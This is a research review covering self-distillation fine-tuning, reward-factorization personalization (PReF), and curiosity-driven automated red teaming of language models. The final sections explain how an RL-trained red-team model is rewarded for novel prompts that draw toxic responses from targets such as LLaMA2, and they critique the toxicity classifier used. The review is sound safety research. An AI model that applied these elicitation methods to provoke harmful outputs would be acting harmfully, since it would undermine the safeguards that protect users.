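Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues found that this can miss much better settings for SFT. On tool use, gentler settings made SFT score 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the sequential experiment with chemistry and then tool use, leaving out medicine because the data was unavailable. When they changed only the settings for tool use, SFT preserved chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

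SDFT also forgot more at high learning rates, although it tolerated a wider range of settings. This is hard to reconcile with *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which proves in a theoretical model that self-distillation retains earlier tasks while SFT erases old solutions that conflict with new ones. SDFT may therefore retain more in practice largely because it needs less careful tuning. However, it takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long to train.

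Self-distillation may also help repair a model that has already lost skills. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), SDFT restored 6.5 points of lost science accuracy, bringing it to 62.5%, without harming tool use. Retraining on the old data raised science accuracy to 66.2% but left tool use at 66.3%, compared with 68.7% after SDFT.

### New facts and answers without reasoning

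To test whether SDFT can teach facts, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on nine natural disasters of 2025, which could not have been in the base model's training data. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. During training, the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer. The strict score below counts only answers with every detail correct. The indirect questions, such as which countries required international aid in 2025, depend on the new facts but don't name the events.

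| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the article text | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Base model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT performed nearly as well as a model that could look up the article. Strict accuracy fell to 75% when the teacher had only the article and not the answer. The test covers few events, and another language model graded the answers, but the gap on indirect questions is large.

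Training on the teacher's probabilities can also pass on its habits. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, which they call a heuristic fix.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on data that gives answers without the reasoning behind them. Before this training, the model scored 31.2% on the medical questions and its answers averaged 4,612 tokens. SFT cut its score to 23.5% and its average answer to 3,273 tokens. With SDFT, it scored 43.7% and its answers averaged 4,180 tokens. This is probably because SFT teaches the model to write short answers like the examples, while the SDFT teacher still reasons in its usual way. However, the researchers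 had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does.

They also tested whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy training. On the tool-use task, they tried both SFT on answers the teacher wrote and training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on those answers. Both did better than ordinary SFT, but neither matched SDFT. The student therefore seems to benefit from guidance on its own answers, at least on this task.

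### Error messages and reference solutions

Two other papers introduced the same basic method in January 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), which Shenfeld co-authored, replaced the expert demonstration with feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message or a failed test for a programming problem. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher can see that too. The paper's algorithm, SDPO, can therefore learn from error messages even when every attempt fails and GRPO has no signal.

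On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. On science and tool-use tasks without written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better on biology after five hours of training. SDPO's results also depended on model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5B model.

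The evidence on forgetting is weaker. After the programming training, the average score on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with SFT on the teacher's answers. These gaps are too small to establish much.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher reference solutions to math problems. Their method, OPSD, raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three math competitions from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. With Qwen3-8B, OPSD reached 64.8% and GRPO 64.0%. These averages use the best score during training for each competition. After 100 steps, OPSD's average for the 8B model was 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best. However, OPSD took much less computation, since it used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000.

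### Damage to mathematical reasoning

Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO's shorter answers as more efficient. One GRPO answer to a chemistry question contained the word "Wait" 25 times and kept repeating the same reasoning, while SDPO's answer was correct and a seventh as long. In mathematics, though, some of these hesitations seem useful. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B reasoning model with SDPO on math problems and gave the teacher full solutions. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

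Kim and colleagues trace the loss to the teacher's confidence. They counted ten words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used them an average of 182.5 times per answer without a solution in its prompt and 8.8 times with one. They then trained the model with SFT on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the hesitant answers lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, and training on the confident ones lowered it to 20.2%.

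As in the Tiger Door problem, a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to check its work, so the student doesn't learn to check its own. The damage was smaller when Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the teacher's solution and left only the final write-up. That may help explain why SDFT worked with Olmo, whose demonstrations contained no reasoning. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't report Olmo's math scores after training.

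In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) question how much the student learns from the solutions. Qwen3 models can answer with long written reasoning (the long mode) or without it (the short mode). Zhao and colleagues had the student practice in the short mode with a teacher in the long mode, then tested the student in the long mode. When Li and colleagues did the same with three Qwen3 models, the average score rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It still rose to 55.4% when they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, so most of the gain came from the difference in modes. With student and teacher both in the long mode, the score fell to 50.7%.

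Another difficulty is that the teacher has to continue from whatever the student has written. In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), SDFT did worse than a method that gives the teacher one of the model's own successful answers. According to the paper, this is because an expert's solution usually begins differently from the student's failed attempt.

In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness even with a separate, stronger teacher. Once the student has gone wrong, the teacher increasingly follows the student's earlier text. They let the teacher insert a single word, such as "But" or "Wait", where the teacher would have changed direction. These words made up only 0.35% of the text, yet accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%. Longer interventions helped less when they came later.

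One response is to limit how far the student follows the teacher. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains the student toward a point between its own probabilities and the teacher's, and adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the student gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, a target halfway between them would be 0.5. iSDFT chooses a different point for each token, according to how much information it should take from the teacher. It beat SDFT on the new task in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. It also had the largest average gain over the base model on all ten added math and coding benchmarks. Like TGRL, it adjusts the teacher's influence during training, but it has no reward for measuring whether following the teacher helps.

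### Learning from users' replies

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the teacher's extra information. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. When the complaint is in its prompt, the model gives the unwanted words a lower probability, and training makes them less likely next time.

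The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained user feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its other scores rose slightly. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got worse at hard math and coding prompts. When the 8B model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its score on those hard prompts fell slightly.

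This training was off-policy, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses in the conversations. SFT on the same responses cut the 4B model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. On-policy data can't explain the difference between self-distillation and SFT, because neither used it here. A likelier reason is that self-distillation, unlike SFT, can lower the probability of the parts of a response that users complained about.

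Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained 4B model to the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

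Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also steer a model that learns from them toward misleading or unsafe answers over time. The researchers say their method can't by itself tell good feedback from manipulation, but suggest that principles in the teacher's prompt might help the teacher interpret what users say.

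## Personalization and red teaming: tests scored by people and by models

Personalization and red teaming have no single right output, so the results depend on who or what judges the text. In Shenfeld's papers on these topics, most scores come from language models and classifiers. One small study with real people supports PReF, his personalization method, but PReF did badly with new users in a later benchmark. The red-teaming method greatly increased the variety of prompts found, but many of the responses its classifier counted as toxic are doubtful cases.

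### A reward for each user

A reward model usually learns from many people's choices pooled together. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, their choices cancel out. Training a separate reward model for each person avoids this, but in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), this approach needed over 500 comparisons from one person to work well. The paper's method, PReF, needs 10 to 20.

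It assumes that each person's taste is a different mixture of a few shared base rewards. The reward of user i for answer y to prompt x is

$$r_i(x,y)=\lambda_i^1\,\phi^1(x,y)+\dots+\lambda_i^J\,\phi^J(x,y)$$

All users share the same J base rewards φ, and each user has their own weights λ. The probability that a user prefers the first of two answers is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards and σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ).

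Suppose one base reward measures formality and another measures length, and a user weights them 1 and −0.5. If the first of two answers scores one point higher on both, its reward is higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) gives a 62% chance that the user prefers it. A user who dislikes length more, with weights of 1 and −2, would prefer it only 27% of the time.

PReF learns the base rewards from users' choices, so nobody has to decide in advance what they measure. The choices are stored in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell holds 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two thin ones, gives a first estimate of each user's weights and each pair's scores. This estimate is rough because each cell records a single choice, not a probability.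 A small language model then learns to predict the scores from the text, after which training adjusts the model and the weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Doubling every score and halving every weight would leave the predictions unchanged, so training also penalizes large weights. The results varied more from run to run without this penalty, or without the decomposition as a starting point. GPT-4's labels for the main directions that PReF had learned in one data set included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

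### Choosing the next question

For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and PReF fits only the weights. It asks the user to choose between two answers, updates the weights, and picks the next pair where its prediction is most uncertain. If d is the difference between two answers' base scores, the uncertainty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d},\qquad H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}+\gamma I$$

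The sum runs over the questions already answered, p_s is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer in question s, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small constant. H grows in the directions that earlier questions have covered.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a user has answered four questions in which the answers differed by (1, 0), choosing each way twice. Each question adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, so its diagonal entries are 1.1 and 0.1. Another question of the same kind has an uncertainty of √(1/1.1), or 0.95. A question with a difference of (0, 1) has an uncertainty of √(1/0.1), or 3.16, so PReF selects that one. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

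PReF then generates answers that score well under the user's reward. It can have a model write many answers and pick the best, or it can use Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), which Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) introduced. VAS trains a second model to estimate the finished answer's reward from a partial answer, without changing the language model's weights. It uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and a developer can combine estimates for several rewards in any proportion.

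Han and his coauthors also found a case where a reward score was misleading. Summaries from PPO, a common RL algorithm, earned a higher reward for conciseness than summaries from VAS, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries 56% of the time. A reward model can also rank finished answers well but guide a language model poorly while it writes one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that research on personalization has mostly overlooked the need for reward models to guide writing well.

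### Simulated users

Most of the evidence for PReF comes from users simulated by GPT-4o. For a data set called Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven traits, such as length and formality, each with two opposite directions. Each user prefers one direction on each of two traits, which gives 84 users, and all of them judged the same 100 pairs of answers.

The second data set, PRISM, contains profiles and preferences from 1,500 real people. These people did not all judge the same answers, so their choices can't fill the table PReF needs. Instead, GPT-4o used the profiles to make about 110,000 choices on their behalf. In both data sets, it received each pair of answers in both orders, in case it favored whichever came first.

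With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted choices better than a single shared reward model did. Its win rate was higher by around 10% on PRISM and over 25% on Attributes. The researchers also compared PReF with two earlier methods, VPL and PAL, on Attributes. VPL turns a user's past choices into a hidden vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL represents each user as a point in a shared space and gives higher scores to answers close to that point.

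| Method | 5 answers from the user | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL did about as well as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. It isn't clear what the percentages measure, since the paper's text calls them a score for predicting choices and the table's caption calls them win rates.

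On PRISM, PReF also beat instructions that participants had written for their own chatbots. Answers that followed those instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalized answers, while PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

These tests show that PReF can recover preferences that GPT-4o simulates. Attributes is an especially favorable case because its users differ along only seven traits and PReF assumes that few dimensions matter. Real people may be less consistent, and the preferences GPT-4o simulates for a given profile may be stereotypes.

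### The study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers 30 times. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the person's weights, with base rewards learned from the simulated users in Attributes. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized one. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

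The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The preference is therefore unlikely to be chance, and it shows that base rewards learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones. But preferences varied widely between volunteers. Some chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The paper's per-person breakdown covers only 25 people.

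The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization. To produce the personalized answers, GPT-4o revised its default answer in many styles, and PReF picked the revision that best fit the user's weights. The default answer went through neither step. To isolate the effect of personalization, the volunteers would also have had to judge revisions chosen for someone else, or chosen by a reward model shared by all users.

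### Later comparisons

Lee, Kweon and colleagues raised the main objection to PReF in 2026, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They point out that PReF estimates a single set of weights for each new user from that user's answers alone, so weights based on three answers look as definite as weights based on thirty. PReF calculates its uncertainty to choose questions but doesn't use it when scoring responses.

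Lee and colleagues' own method, VRF, represents each user as a probability distribution and compares it with preference patterns learned from the whole population. They compared VRF with PReF on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, at its most diverse setting. For users seen in training, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices correctly, compared with 90.3% for a reward model shared by all users. For new users, PReF's accuracy fell to 81.1%, while the shared model reached 90.5% and VRF 95.1%. They also left PReF out of two analyses on PRISM because its performance was unstable.

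This is a serious result because PReF is meant for new users, but the benchmark gives each method a fixed set of past choices, so PReF could not pick its own questions.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared methods for selecting the best of 64 explanations of why a product or place suits a user. They scored each explanation by its word overlap with the user's own text. PReF scored lower than VPL on all three data sets, for example 0.179 against 0.192 on Yelp. But giving each user another user's fitted weights changed the scores by at most 0.0008. The model that wrote the explanations had already seen a profile of the user, which left little for any of these methods to personalize.

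Evidence from real users is available for LoRe, a closely related method that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) developed. It also combines shared base rewards with a user's own weights. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, tested it on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and between chatbot answers. They did not test PReF. The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly for new users:

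| Method | Reddit summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| PerSPL | 70.1% | 81.0% |

LoRe beat the shared model by four points on summaries but made almost no difference on chatbot answers. PerSPL, which also learns from answers that nobody has rated, gained more. VPL and PAL used smaller and older language models than the other methods, which probably explains part of their poor results. The gains from personalization look much smaller with real users than in PReF's simulations.

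### Why automated red teaming repeats itself

Red teaming differs from an ordinary benchmark because the tests don't exist beforehand. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compare a benchmark to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them. People first did this by hand, which is slow and expensive. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated it by using RL to train one language model to write prompts for a target model. A classifier scored the target's responses, and more toxic responses gave the red-team model a higher reward.

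This kind of training tends to settle on a few prompts. Suppose one prompt earns a reward of 0.95 and twenty others earn 0.90. The model gets the highest average reward by using the first prompt every time, although a developer would want to know about all 21. Training usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the prompts close to natural language, but the penalty doesn't reward new prompts.

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of reward, so that the red-team model π maximizes the average of

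$$R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\ln\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_1B_1(x)+\lambda_2B_2(x)$$

Here z is the red-team model's input, x is the prompt it writes, R(y) is the toxicity of the target's response y, and π_ref is the red-team model before training. The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's choices random by favoring prompts to which it currently assigns low probability. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards that fall as a prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones, in wording for B₁ and in meaning for B₂.

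Only the novelty rewards depend on what the model has already tried. A model could get a good entropy bonus by choosing at random among the same few prompts forever, but its novelty rewards would fall each time it repeated a prompt. In the example, if the best prompt loses 0.5 for similarity to earlier attempts and an untried one loses 0.1, their totals are 0.45 and 0.80, so training now favors the untried prompt.

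### Gains in variety

The first test targeted a small GPT-2 model that continued movie reviews. Curiosity-driven red teaming drew about as many toxic responses as the other RL methods, using much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it drew more toxic responses than the other methods and its prompts were more varied. One of those other methods rewarded variety in the target's responses, but its red-team model still reused similar prompts.

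The difference was largest against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues generated 120,000 prompts with each method and counted the distinct ones whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Their method found around 50,000 and the others typically around 500. Plain RL also varied widely between runs, finding 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in its four runs against GPT-3.5.

They used the movie-review test to find out which parts of the method mattered. A stronger KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no setting made them both varied and effective. Sampling words more randomly during training helped, but much less than curiosity did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning and had no effect on variety in wording. Each novelty reward improved variety, and all three additions together worked best. A practical weakness is that developers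 have to tune the weights of these rewards, or training can favor novelty over finding toxic responses.

All the target language models date from 2023 or earlier, so these counts are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. The experiments also don't test whether training on the discovered prompts would make the target safer.

### The 196 prompts against LLaMA2

Meta had trained LLaMA2-7b-chat on human preferences to avoid toxic answers, and reported that it gave none on a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led it to give responses a classifier labeled as toxic. They used a red-team model with 137 million weights, about a fiftieth of the target's size.

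They and their colleagues, 16 people in all, also tried for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts led to a response that scored above 0.5. This is weaker evidence for automation than it seems. If the automated search used 40,000 prompts, as the other instruction-following tests did, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time.

It is also unclear how many of the 196 responses are actually toxic. The paper prints 14 examples, and most read as odd refusals in which LLaMA2 says that an ordinary question makes no sense and then gives a false reason. One response denies that cats can be friends with humans, and the classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic. Another claims that children can't do anything for their parents (85%), and a third that college football isn't a real activity (51%). At least one is closer to an insult,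 because it denies that a cook of a certain nationality has a personal life.

LLaMA2's system prompt included an instruction to point out questions that make no sense, which helps explain these responses. The classifier was trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech, so it may flag any sentence that denies someone's abilities or feelings. RL makes such errors more likely to appear in the results because it searches for whatever the classifier scores highly. If there were 40,000 responses, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce all 196.

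Hong and colleagues did check a different classifier, the one they used for the other language models. On responses from Dolly, its scores agreed closely with those of two other classifiers, including the one used for LLaMA2. They then asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 responses from each method:

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

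The classifier and GPT-4 gave the same label about 76% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the classifier is reliable. But the classifier labeled 44.5% of the responses toxic, and GPT-4 labeled only about half of those toxic (23.6% of all responses). The paper reports a precision of 0.71, but precision should be the share of the classifier's toxic labels that GPT-4 confirmed, which is 0.53 according to the table. The 0.71 matches the share of GPT-4's non-toxic responses that the classifier also labeled non-toxic.

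GPT-4 is not a perfect judge either, but its instructions defined toxicity as anything that could make anyone uncomfortable, and a narrower definition would probably have confirmed even fewer cases. Some of the Dolly responses printed in the paper are openly racist or sexually explicit, so the method does find real faults. The comparison with GPT-4 did not include LLaMA2, so the 196 responses had no second judge.
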